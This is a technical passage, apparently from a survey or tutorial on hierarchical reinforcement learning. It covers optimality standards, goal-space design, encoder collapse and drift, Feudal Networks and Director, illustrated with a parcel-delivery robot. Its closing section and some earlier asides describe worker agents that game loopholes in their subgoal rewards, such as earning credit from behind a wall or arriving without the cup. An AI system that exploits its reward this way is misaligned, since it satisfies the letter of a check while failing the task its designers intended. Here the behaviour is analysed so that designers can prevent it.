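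A smaller game shows the same thing. The agent has 40 steps in which it can collect up to 20 piles of gold, worth a point each, and take a staircase that gives 20 points and ends the game. Doing only one of these earns at most 20 points, while collecting eight piles and then leaving earns 28. SOL came close to 28, and the other agents levelled off lower.

Henaff and colleagues also ran SOL with every option given the task reward, as in option-critic. That version did no better than the single-level agents. Neither hierarchy nor well-chosen option rewards worked without the other, so much of the credit belongs to the people who knew to reward health and score. Some long tasks also didn't need a hierarchy. Single-level agents solved all the standard versions of a maze benchmark once they had trained for long enough, and SOL did better only in a new maze where the agent had to start by moving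 away from the goal.

### A menu or a description

A menu works best when a few behaviours cover most of the task and the designer can build or reward each one separately. It also suits behaviours that have no natural end state. In NetHack, for example, "raise the score" is a useful instruction that can't be expressed as a position on the map. If an engineer already has a reliable docking routine, the manager only has to learn when to call it.

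A described subgoal is better when the manager needs many different outcomes of the same kind. A robot that serves 200 desks would need 200 menu entries, each trained separately. A worker that takes map coordinates can practise on all the desks at once and has some chance of reaching a new one. The doorway options in the four rooms failed on a goal in the middle of a room because no option ended there. A manager that could name any cell would have avoided this problem. But with described subgoals, the designer has to write a reward that workers can't earn without achieving the intended outcome. If the system learns its own goal space, the designer must also guard against goal-space collapse, in which different outcomes become indistinguishable.

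Designers can combine a menu of skills with goals set by the manager, because an option may take a parameter. A menu can list "drive to $(x, y)$" beside "dock with the charger", and only the driving skill needs a reward for reaching whatever point the manager chooses. Even if the worker carries out every order perfectly, the whole system can perform below its best, because the fixed subtasks may not fit together well.

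## What is lost when each subgoal is solved perfectly

Suppose the parcel robot is in a room with two doors, and the desk it must reach is somewhere outside.

| Route | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Right door | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The manager orders the worker to leave the room, and the worker loses 1 point of reward for every step until it is outside. It therefore takes the left door, which scores −2 instead of −4, but the delivery then takes 11 steps instead of 7. The extra 4 steps come from how the designer divided the task. The order was sensible, because the robot does have to leave the room, and the worker followed it as well as possible, without cheating the way it did when it parked behind a wall.

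### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich defined two standards for judging such a system in his work on MAXQ. A system is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the hierarchy would earn more task reward. Leaving by the left door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows the worker to leave by the right door, which earns more task reward. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had missed the difference because each of their subtasks could end in only one state.

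A hierarchically optimal policy may still fall short of the best possible policy if the hierarchy rules that policy out. In one of Dietterich's experiments, a taxi passenger sometimes changed destination just after the taxi set off. The best hierarchical policy responded slowly because a driving subtask runs until the taxi reaches the address it was given. MAXQ reached that policy after about 40,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning took about twice as long to match it, but could then improve to the true optimum. MAXQ also reached the true optimum once it could reconsider its subtask at every step.

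The name MAXQ refers to a way of splitting up values, which shows what the worker in the two-door room is missing. If task $i$ calls subtask $a$ in state $s$, the value of that call is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the reward earned during the subtask, and $C(i,s,a)$, the *completion function*, is the discounted reward earned afterwards in the parent task. The same formula splits $V(a,s)$ again at the next level down. For a taxi one step from its passenger, Dietterich adds −1 for driving there, −1 for the pickup and 12 for the delivery (a reward of 20 minus 1 for each of 8 steps), which gives 10.

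In the two-door room, $V$ is −2 and $C$ is −9 if the robot leaves by the left door, and $V$ is −4 and $C$ is −3 if it leaves by the right. The worker maximises only $V$, so it takes the left door. The manager learns $C$ but can't use it to change the worker's choice of door, because the only order it can give is "leave the room".

Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, avoid this loss by training every level on the task reward. A designer writes a hierarchy of partial programs, such as one for crossing a hallway that might fix most of the robot's behaviour but leave open whether to follow a wall or back away from an obstacle. A single Q-learner learns all these choices, and Parr and Russell prove that it converges to the best policy the programs allow, a guarantee called hierarchical optimality. If a program for leaving the room left the choice of door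 open, the learner would value the right door more because the walk that follows is shorter.

In a maze with about 3,600 states, Parr and Russell's method needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, Q-learning had not matched the method's final result. Parr and Russell point out that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into its programs.

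### Two repairs

One fix is to name the door in the subgoal. If the manager can order "leave by the left door" or "leave by the right door", it can compare −11 with −7 and choose the right door. The worker still just takes the shortest route to its subgoal.

The other fix is to give the worker a bonus reward of $p$ for leaving by the right-hand door. The worker then scores −2 for the left-hand door and $p - 4$ for the right-hand one, so any bonus above 2 changes its choice. The true difference in value between the two exits is 6, because the desk is 9 steps from the left-hand door and 3 from the right-hand one.

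A premium of 3 is enough for a robot that starts in this square, but only a premium of 6 gives the best choice from every square in the room. If the doors are $d_L$ and $d_R$ steps away, the worker goes right when $d_R - d_L < p$, while the right door gives the shorter delivery when $d_R - d_L < 6$. With a premium of 3, a robot that starts 1 step from the left door and 5 from the right goes left and takes 10 steps instead of 8. With a premium of 10, a robot that starts 1 step from the left door and 9 from the right goes right and takes 12 steps instead of 10.

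Dietterich applies the same fix to his own maze, but notes that it requires the programmer to guess values that the system hasn't learned yet. Dean and Lin had proposed starting with rough guesses, solving all the subtasks, using the results to correct the guesses, and repeating. This procedure converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, though it isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem. In practice, Dietterich gave every acceptable ending a reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This steers workers away from bad endings but doesn't rank the good ones, so it wouldn't solve the two-door problem.

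A badly chosen set of endings can waste many more than four steps. Dietterich's maze has two rooms, with the goal in the right-hand one. If the subtask for the right-hand room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot will leave from most squares, because a door is nearer than the goal. The subtask for the left-hand room then sends it back, so the robot loops between the rooms forever, even though it solves both subtasks optimally.

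Both repairs give the worker information about what comes after the subgoal. The manager sends it through the subgoal by naming a door, and the designer sends it through the reward by adding a premium. Giving the worker part of the task reward also sends this information through the reward. Alternatively, a designer could include the desk's location in the subgoal and let the worker determine which door is better. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses MAXQ to control a simulated vehicle, notes that designers can limit this to the subtasks that need it. Letting the manager interrupt the worker, which shortened routes between landmarks, would not help here, because the manager has no better order to give.

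### The price in reusable skills

If the desk moves to a spot 3 steps from the left door and 9 from the right, a worker trained with the premium of 6 still goes right and takes 13 steps, because the premium fitted its skill to the desk's old position. The original worker, trained without reference to the desk, goes left and takes 5.

Dietterich calls a skill like the original worker's *context-free*. It works for any destination, but its route is best for only some of them. To make the skill hierarchically optimal, the worker would in general have to know everything that affects the rewards after it leaves the room. With 100 possible desks, it would have to learn up to 100 versions of "leave the room", or one version with the desk as an extra input. It would also lose the savings MAXQ gained in the taxi task by ignoring parts of the state.

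If the manager names the door, the worker can reuse more of what it has learned. Both door skills remain correct after the desk moves, and the manager only has to relearn which one to order. However, the worker has more skills to learn, and the manager has more orders to choose from.

Later work reduced this trade-off. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) let subtasks ignore much of the state while keeping hierarchical optimality, and learned better policies faster on two versions of the taxi task. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) showed that in many cases a subtask can get the values of its exits from the Q-functions of the levels above it, without a large table of its own. The subtask still needs information about what follows, but often in a compact form.

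Sometimes the worker doesn't need the information. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) assumes that locally optimal policies combine into a globally optimal one, partly because a finished task may have no influence on later tasks. If both doors were equally far from the desk, the worker could safely take the one nearer to it at the start. But a subtask with only one exit can still affect what follows, since the robot may arrive too fast or without its parcel.

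### Experiments with ill-matched subtasks

A poor decomposition can also slow down learning, even when it doesn't rule out the best policy. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in the grid of four rooms that Sutton and colleagues had used. The agent started in the upper left room and earned a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower right corner. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. Agents could always make single moves, and some also had four options, each of which followed the best route to one doorway. The researchers averaged 50 runs for each of four agents:

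| When and where the options were available | Result |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary Q-learning) | The baseline |
| From the start, in every room | Much slower than the baseline |
| In every room, but only after 20 episodes | Same as the baseline at first, then quickly reached the best policy |
| From the start, except in the goal's room | Faster than the baseline |

The agent with the most freedom to use the options did worst, although the options were flawless. Until an agent first finds the goal, it chooses at random, and in most cells half of its eight choices were options. Each option took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. The chance of making five choices in a row without picking an option is 1 in 32, and the agent also had to move in the right directions.

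Jong and colleagues then gave agents high initial estimates for every action, so that they explored systematically instead of wandering. With this change, options neither slowed nor sped up learning, even when one led straight to the goal. Options helped again when they replaced single moves outside the goal's room, because the agent then had far fewer states to explore. These results come from one small maze, but they show that even a perfect skill can be available in the wrong place or too early in training.

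*Reward Machines* (2020) measured a loss in the final policy like the one in the two-door example. A *reward machine* is a chart of a task's stages, with a rule for the reward at each stage. The paper's hierarchical method trains one option for each move between stages. If the task is to fetch coffee and take it to an office, the coffee option goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter. Over 60 runs in an office gridworld, the hierarchical method learned faster at first, but a non-hierarchical method later overtook it. The non-hierarchical method trained a single policy on the whole task and used each step of experience to learn about every stage at once.

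The difference was larger for a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, the hierarchical agent completed about 6 laps and the non-hierarchical one 9. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed until it reached each point, then overshot and had to brake, while the non-hierarchical agent learned to slow down beforehand. Each subtask had only one place to end, and the hierarchical agent lost laps because it arrived there too fast.

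A manager can also lose reward by letting each subtask run to its end. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a gridworld in which every step costs 1 and calculated the expected return exactly, keeping the subtasks' own policies fixed:

| How the manager trained | Return if it waits for each subtask to end | Return if it chooses again at every step |
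|---|---|---|
| Waiting for each subtask to end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The manager trained to wait saved only one step when it could reconsider its subgoal at every step. A manager trained to reconsider saved three more steps, but did worst of all when it had to wait. Reconsidering is as safe here as interrupting an option, but Liu and Jing show that it can lower the return when there are more than two levels, because a lower subtask may pursue a different reward from the task above it.

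### Why accept a worse policy

A hierarchical agent that takes 11 steps to make a delivery is still better than an agent that never makes it. On the running task in *Reward Machines*, the hierarchical agent completed six laps, while a standard single-level method was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. Klissarov and colleagues compare using a hierarchy to programming in a high-level language. Assembly language gives finer control over the hardware, but most large software projects would be infeasible if programmers had to use it.

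The loss can also be small. In a 10-by-10 maze where agents travelled between landmarks, Dietterich's method learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning. Once it could reconsider at every step, its routes averaged only about one step longer than the best ones.

In *Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation*, Wöhlke, Schmitt and van Hoof (2021) deliberately accept recursive optimality. Their manager plans over the cells of a rough floor plan, and their worker earns reward only for reaching the next cell. They acknowledge that the combined route may not be the best. In return, the short subtasks need less data, and the worker can use its skill in new layouts. In simulation, their system did much better than single-level reinforcement learning.

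This defence is weaker when a non-hierarchical method can use the same knowledge of the task. The non-hierarchical agent that ran nine laps had the same chart of stages as the hierarchical one that ran six. But in a second running task, where the robot had to pass a series of markers in one direction, the hierarchical agent did best, finishing in under 90 steps. The other method was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Running at full speed to each marker was close to the best policy for the whole course, so solving each subtask separately lost little.

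Dietterich recommends starting with context-free subtasks and relaxing them where necessary. A designer can find where this is needed by checking how much the expected return afterward differs between end states that the subtask treats as the same. In the two-door room, reaching "outside" can leave 3 or 9 more steps, depending on the door, so that subtask needs a more specific goal.

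## Choosing or learning the space of subgoals

A manager can only set goals that its goal space can express. In the two-door room, "outside" was too coarse a goal, and specifying the door solved the problem. A designer can choose the goal coordinates by hand when a robot has a map, but the right coordinates are less obvious when it has only a camera. Many designers therefore train a neural network, called an *encoder*, to turn each observation into a short list of numbers, and the manager sets its goals in terms of those numbers.

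### Hand-made goal spaces

The most common hand-made goal space is position. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, tested how much damage such a space can take. A simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a random point, or pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. Goals were $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates. The researchers altered these coordinates for a single-level agent and for a two-level agent whose manager set goals for a worker:

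| Change to the coordinates | Single-level agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate two axes by 45 degrees | No effect | No effect |
| Add a little random noise | Slower learning | Almost no effect |
| Add a fourth coordinate that is always 0 | No effect | Failed to converge |

The two-level agent converged after 10 rounds of training without the useless fourth coordinate, but had not converged after 100 with it. Dwiel and colleagues think the manager had difficulty learning that only a thin slice of its goal space was valid. The gripper had to come within 0.1 of its subgoal, measured over all coordinates. If the manager set the useless coordinate to 0.08, the gripper had to come within 0.06 in the real ones, and if it set the useless coordinate to 0.1, the gripper had to match the real ones exactly. Penalising the manager for unreachable goals did not solve the problem.

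These tests cover one robot arm and one hierarchical algorithm, but they suggest that a goal space should leave out anything the task doesn't need and that its axes can point in any direction.

Using a robot's position as the subgoal has two drawbacks. First, the robot may not know its position. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* that earlier maze experiments supplied it, through global coordinates or a view from above. Second, the robot's position may be the wrong subgoal. If the task is to push a block, the block's position matters more.

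Using the whole observation as the goal would preserve all its information, but the manager would have to generate a complete camera image for each goal. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), agents that used raw observations as goals made no progress on most tasks. An encoder is meant to give the manager a smaller goal space.

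### Goal-space collapse

Let $\phi(s)$ be the encoder's output for state $s$, and let the worker's reward be $-\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g \rVert$, the negative distance between the encoded state and the subgoal. An obvious way to train the encoder is to adjust it, along with the worker, so that this reward rises. But the reward has a trivial maximum:

$$\phi(s) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad g = 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g \rVert = 0$$

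*Goal-space collapse* occurs when every state has the same code. The manager then has only one goal to set, and the worker gets a perfect score whatever it does.

Training can reach this point gradually. The parcel robot's subgoal rewards added up to −15 when it drove to a waypoint six metres away, compared with −60 if it had stood still. An encoder that shrinks all distances a hundredfold changes these totals to −0.15 and −0.60. Both totals are higher, although the robot drives no better, and the difference that the worker learns from has shrunk from 45 to 0.45.

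A designer can detect collapse by encoding a fixed set of clearly different states and measuring the distances between their codes. If the lift, the corridor and the far desk all have nearly the same code, the space has collapsed.

A goal space can fail even when its codes are well spread out. It may have a *partial loss* of task-relevant detail, for example if it distinguishes every place in the building but not whether the robot is carrying the parcel. The codes may also *drift*, so that a code that meant "the corridor" early in training later means "the lift".

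### Feudal Networks

Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided rewarding the encoder for small distances. At each step, their agent, FuN, works as follows.

1. A shared perception network turns the screen image $x_t$ into features $z_t$, which both levels use.
2. The manager turns $z_t$ into its own latent state $s_t$. From this and its memory, it computes a goal $g_t$, a vector of length 1.
3. The worker adds up the goals from the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments. A linear projection turns the sum into 16 numbers, $w_t$.
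4. The worker's own network turns $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$ with one row of 16 numbers per action. The product $U_t w_t$ gives each action a score, and the scores determine the action probabilities.

In the design by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the manager's goal is a direction in its latent space. They reasoned that a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also apply in many states, as "swim up for air" does in a submarine game. The worker's subgoal reward is the average cosine similarity between recent changes in the latent state and the goals set when those changes began. The worker also receives the task reward, a choice tested in later experiments.

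The manager's memory is a recurrent network with ten groups of cells that update in turn, one per step. Each group therefore changes only every tenth step, which helps it retain information for longer.

The manager learns by the update

$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M \, \nabla_\theta \cos\!\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

where $A_t^M$ is the manager's advantage and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Suppose the goal was $(1, 0)$ and the latent state actually moved by $(3, 4)$. The cosine similarity is 0.6. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction of travel, $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the return was worse, it turns the goal away. The manager doesn't need to know which actions produced the movement.

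Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a *transition policy gradient*. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. The transition policy gradient treats the agent's state $c$ steps later as the manager's action. If the worker's direction of travel is distributed around the goal direction with probability proportional to $e^{\cos(s_{t+c}-s_t,\,g_t)}$, the logarithm of that probability is the cosine plus a constant, and the ordinary policy gradient becomes the update above. This assumption is poor early in training, when the worker rarely follows the goal, but the subgoal reward trains the worker to follow it, which makes the assumption more accurate.

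Two safeguards keep the goals meaningful. First, the manager's update treats $s_t$ and $s_{t+c}$ as fixed, so no gradient passes through them. Otherwise training could raise the cosine by changing the encoder until any movement counted as movement in the goal direction. Second, the projection that turns goals into $w_t$ has no bias term, because with one the worker could learn to set $w_t$ to a constant and ignore the manager. A projection that cancels every goal then gives $w_t = 0$, which makes all actions equally likely. However, $w_t$ can still be constant if the manager issues the same goal at every step.

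The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with lethal traps and very few rewards. FuN solved the first room, worth 400 points, in under 200 million steps, then visited several more rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. A single-level agent with a similar number of parameters took over 300 million steps to reach 400 and stayed there until about 900 million. The learning curves average the best five agents from a large search over settings, so they show what the method can achieve, not how a typical run performs. Two of FuN's learned goals matched places that earlier researchers had picked by hand, a ladder and a key. Among the other games, FuN scored about seven times as much as the next best agent on Frostbite, but the single-level agent scored higher on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

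Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained the same network without a subgoal reward, using gradients from the worker's actions to adjust the manager's goals. It learned something but did significantly worse than FuN. This supports keeping the two training signals separate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient because the subgoal reward was also removed. Goals defined as absolute locations also did worse than goals defined as directions.

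A transfer test gives further evidence that the goals had a meaning of their own. The researchers trained agents that repeated each chosen action four times, then made them choose at every step and lengthened the manager's interval to match. The earlier training helped FuN on every game tested, but the single-level agent only on Ms. Pacman.

### Preserving what the best policy needs

FuN's training doesn't specify which differences between states the latent space must keep. Nachum and colleagues approached this problem by asking how much task reward a manager can lose by setting goals in a compressed space, compared with an ideal manager that can pick any behaviour for the next $c$ steps.

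Suppose that for every state and every such behaviour, the real manager has some goal that makes the worker visit nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest mismatch, as a weighted average over the interval, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Their result then limits the loss in value from any state to

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\;\varepsilon$$

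where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. An encoder can therefore discard anything that doesn't limit the outcomes the manager can bring about. A collapsed space fails the condition badly, because its single goal can produce only one behaviour from each state.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 10$ and rewards no larger than 1, a mismatch of 0.01 permits a loss of about 21 when the highest possible return is 100. The bound also requires the mismatch to be small everywhere, but training can only reduce the average error on recorded experience.

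The training loss that follows from this theory has two terms. A second network, $\psi(s,a)$, predicts the code of a future state from the current state and the planned actions. If $s'$ is the state that actually followed and $\tilde{s}$ stands for states drawn at random from memory, the loss for one prediction is

$$D\big(\phi(s'), \psi(s,a)\big) + \log \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{s}} \; e^{-D(\phi(\tilde{s}),\, \psi(s,a))}$$

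The first term pulls the prediction towards the state that followed, and the second pushes random states away from it. If the encoder collapses, giving every state the same code, all the distances are equal, the terms cancel and the loss is 0. If instead the prediction is exact, and one of four random states has the predicted code while the other three lie at a distance of 4 from it, the loss is about −1.33. Training therefore favours the informative encoder over the collapsed one.

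In tests with a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant"), this was the only learned goal space that performed nearly as well as true $x$–$y$ positions. An encoder trained end to end on the reinforcement learning objective mostly failed.

In one task, the ant had to push a block through a maze. Nachum and colleagues tested what information the code kept by altering either the ant's or the block's coordinates in the observation and measuring how far the code moved. The code changed much more when they altered the coordinates of the block, whose position largely determines the task reward. Designers can use the same test to check whether a code has partly lost a detail, as long as that detail is easy to alter in the observation.

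### Keeping what changes slowly

A simpler loss uses only the order of events. States one step apart should have similar codes, and states a full goal interval apart should have different ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, use a version that the group had introduced in an earlier method called LESSON:

$$\lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert + \max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+c}) \rVert\big)$$

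The margin $\delta$ is the desired distance between states $c$ steps apart. Suppose $\delta = 2$, $c = 10$, and the parcel robot drives in a straight line while a loose wheel cover swings back and forth, returning to its starting angle every ten steps.

| What the encoder records | Distance after 1 step | Distance after 10 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (collapse) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Position, at 0.1 per step | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
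| Position, at 0.2 per step | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Angle of the wheel cover | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The loss penalises a collapsed representation, and it penalises encoding the fast-moving wheel cover even more, so the learned subgoal space keeps features that change steadily over a goal interval. These features suit navigation, but the space may barely represent a brief event such as the parcel falling off, because the loss doesn't take the task into account.

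The loss also places no constraint on states more than $c$ steps apart. In a U-shaped corridor, Li and colleagues found that the two ends had codes close together, although the robot needed many steps to travel between them. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn that this kind of loss may still produce degenerate codes. They replace the second term with one that grows steeply as the two codes approach each other, roughly $0.1 / \lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+c}) \rVert$.

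### When the codes drift

An encoder that learns alongside the two policies keeps changing the meaning of the manager's subgoals. Suppose the manager has stored an experience in which the subgoal $(2, 0)$ sent the robot to the corridor and led to a delivery. After an encoder update, $(2, 0)$ may represent the lift instead. The stored experience is then misleading, even if the worker reaches every subgoal it is given. This drift adds to the non-stationarity caused by the worker's own learning.

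A designer can measure drift by encoding the same batch of states at different points in training. Li and colleagues did this for an ant in a U-shaped maze and found that the correct subgoal from the starting position changed from "up" after 250,000 steps to "right" after 650,000. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) plots the learned space after 2,000 and 4,000 episodes beside the state space to check whether connected states have connected encodings.

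To reduce drift, Li and colleagues add a penalty for moving codes that already work:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,\lVert \phi(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s) \rVert\big]$$

The weight $\lambda(s)$ is positive for the 30% of sampled states that fit the main loss best and zero for the rest, so the encoder can still learn about new areas. With this penalty, codes near the start of the maze changed little after 250,000 steps. Combining the penalty with extra training on poorly encoded states helped more when agents received images than when they received coordinates. Stability alone is weak evidence that the codes are useful, because a collapsed encoder, which gives every state the same code, is also stable.

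Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. They treat the encoder's output as a noisy reading of the true code and smooth it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. For two states a distance $D$ apart, the correlation is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,D}{\ell}\right) e^{-\sqrt{3}\,D/\ell}$$

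where the length scale $\ell$ is learned. States one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.48, and states three apart have one of 0.03. Each code therefore draws on many related states, so a single odd observation has less influence. The method preserves smoothness, which could be a disadvantage where a thin wall separates two similar-looking states.

In a maze with random shifts to the ant's position, the codes learned with the Gaussian process barely changed after 5 million steps, while those from LESSON and from Li and colleagues' method kept moving. Performance also fell less than with those two methods as the shifts grew larger. Most of the improvement came from adding the Gaussian process to a loss like LESSON's. All three methods with learned spaces beat a method with a hand-made one, but the methods differed in other ways too. In Nachum and colleagues' more direct comparison,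 true positions were still the standard for learned spaces to match.

### Director's discrete codes

Hafner and colleagues built Director, an agent that learns from camera images. It first learns a *world model*, a network that compresses what the agent has seen into 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change. Because the model must also reconstruct the images, those numbers can't all collapse to one value.

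Choosing 1,024 numbers for each order would be hard for a manager, so Director compresses them again. A *goal autoencoder* describes each state with eight choices from eight options each, which allows about 16.8 million codes. Its decoder turns a code $z$ back into a full state, and the two halves train together on the loss

$$\lVert \text{dec}(z) - s \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\text{enc}(z \mid s)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big]$$

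The first term is the error in the reconstructed state. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from a uniform distribution $p(z)$, and encourages the encoder to use all the codes. If every state had the same code, the decoder could only return an average state, so the first term would be large.

This loss preserves numerically large differences, which are not always the ones that matter. In a toy version with two codes, $\beta = 1$, and two equally common states, separating the states fully adds 0.69 to the second term. If the states are −1 and 1, giving both the same description adds 1 in reconstruction error, so the encoder separates them. If they are −0.5 and 0.5, the shared description adds only 0.25, so the encoder merges them. The encoder could omit a small parcel in a large camera image for the same reason.

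Every eight steps, Director's manager picks a code, and the decoder turns it into a target state for the worker. The worker doesn't receive the code, so changes in the code's meaning affect it less. In the standard version, the worker's only reward is for similarity to the target. The manager receives the task reward plus a bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which are usually new.

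Director solved four mazes in which an ant saw only through its own camera and earned a reward only at the goal. A single-level agent with the same kind of world model solved only the smallest maze. When the manager had to choose all 1,024 numbers directly, the agent did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarest, which agrees with Dwiel and colleagues' finding about useless coordinates. The manager's exploration bonus was also necessary in the ant maze, so the goal codes explain only part of Director's success there. *MRS* (2025) builds on the same autoencoder.

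The decoder also turns the goals into images that people can inspect. In a survival game, the manager directed the worker to collect wood by setting a goal that showed a fuller inventory. In Pong, the goal showed a higher score, and the worker had to work out how to achieve it.

### Which details to lose

Losing detail can be useful. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) train a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below, in its own latent space. Training a model to predict codes can make them collapse, as rewarding small distances can, because a constant code is perfectly predictable. Each level's loss therefore includes a term that keeps its codes spread out in a standard normal distribution. Each level plans by searching for actions, without a worker trained by reward, and its predicted states become subgoals for the level below.

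To find out what each level had kept, the researchers trained small networks, called *probes*, to recover facts about the state from that level's code. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. In an ant maze, the ant's position remained easy to recover at every level, while its body pose became harder to recover at higher levels. This happened only where some parts of the state changed much faster than others. In tasks where a robot moved objects, the levels discarded little.

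Planning with three levels raised success in the ant maze from 18% to 73% and took less computation. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar planner whose levels share one latent space. Zhang and colleagues' three-level version of that planner succeeded only a little over half as often as H-JEPA in the ant maze, but did about equally well on two of the other three tasks. Separate goal spaces can therefore help, but not on every task.

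An encoder can discard information the worker needs. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when the encoder learns from value estimates, a common choice for agents that learn from fixed datasets. For example, suppose an agent on a number line can step left or right. Goals one step to its left and one step to its right have the same value because they are equally far away. An encoder that keeps only the distance predicts values perfectly, but the worker can't tell which way to go.

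They measure the loss by how much the goal $G$ would still reveal about the best action $A$ to someone who already knew the state $S$ and the code $Z$:

$$\Delta_A = I(A;\, G \mid S, Z)$$

On the number line, if both goals are equally likely, $\Delta_A$ is one bit, because the worker learns nothing about whether to go left or right. Training cannot make up for a positive $\Delta_A$, because the missing information never reaches the worker. In a small grid world where $\Delta_A$ could be calculated exactly, success depended much more on $\Delta_A$ than on how well the code preserved values. A code that kept the directions to the goal but lost the distances worked well.

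In larger tasks nobody can calculate $\Delta_A$ exactly, but a designer can give the worker perfect subgoals from a planner and see whether it succeeds. Hyeon and colleagues did this with a robot arm that moves cubes. Workers with value-based codes did much worse than workers with codes trained for choosing actions, even though the value estimates were reliable.

Their remedy is to train the encoder together with the worker to predict good actions from the dataset. This loss discourages the encoder from merging a left-hand goal with a right-hand one, because an encoder that merges them predicts the recorded actions badly. That is why the worker's gradients can train the goal code here, despite the apparent conflict with the Feudal Networks result. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a slight improvement on maze tasks from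 training the encoder with the policies' losses.

With the manager choosing the subgoals again, the success rates on two of the cube tasks were:

| What the manager specifies | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | 27% | 23% |
| An autoencoder's code | 35% | 24% |
| A code trained to predict values | 26% | 16% |
| A code trained to predict actions | 42% | 41% |

Full-state subgoals keep everything the worker could need, but they did poorly because the manager had to predict many irrelevant details. On the four-cube task, changing from the value-based code to the action-based one raised success from 1% to 28%. On the two-cube task, however, a single-level agent succeeded 69% of the time, well ahead of every hierarchy.

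## Writing the worker's reward, and how workers satisfy it cheaply

After deciding what goals the manager can set, the designer needs a formula to score the worker's attempts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) sorts existing formulas into three kinds. Some reward the worker for being close to the subgoal, some reward it for moving in a given direction, and some penalise every action that doesn't reach the subgoal immediately. Each has its own loopholes that a worker can exploit.

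### Reached or not

The simplest worker reward depends only on whether the worker reaches its subgoal. In *MGHRL* (2019), which trains simulated robot arms, each subgoal is a position, and the worker receives 0 when the gripper is within a set distance of it and −1 otherwise. Wöhlke and colleagues also reward the worker only for reaching the subgoal. Language models can learn from this kind of reward too. In *Multi$^2$* (2026), a planner sets subgoals in a text-based crafting game, and an executor gets an extra reward when it satisfies the current one, such as the next step of a recipe.

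The loopholes here are in the definition of arrival. Success at the whole task has no effect on the *MGHRL* worker's reward, so if the manager sends the gripper to a shelf to put down a cup, the worker gets the same reward whether or not the gripper arrives with the cup. The distance threshold adds another loophole, which let the parcel robot collect its reward from behind a wall. A tighter threshold shrinks that loophole but makes a first success less likely, and until one happens, every attempt gets the same score, so the worker has nothing to learn from.

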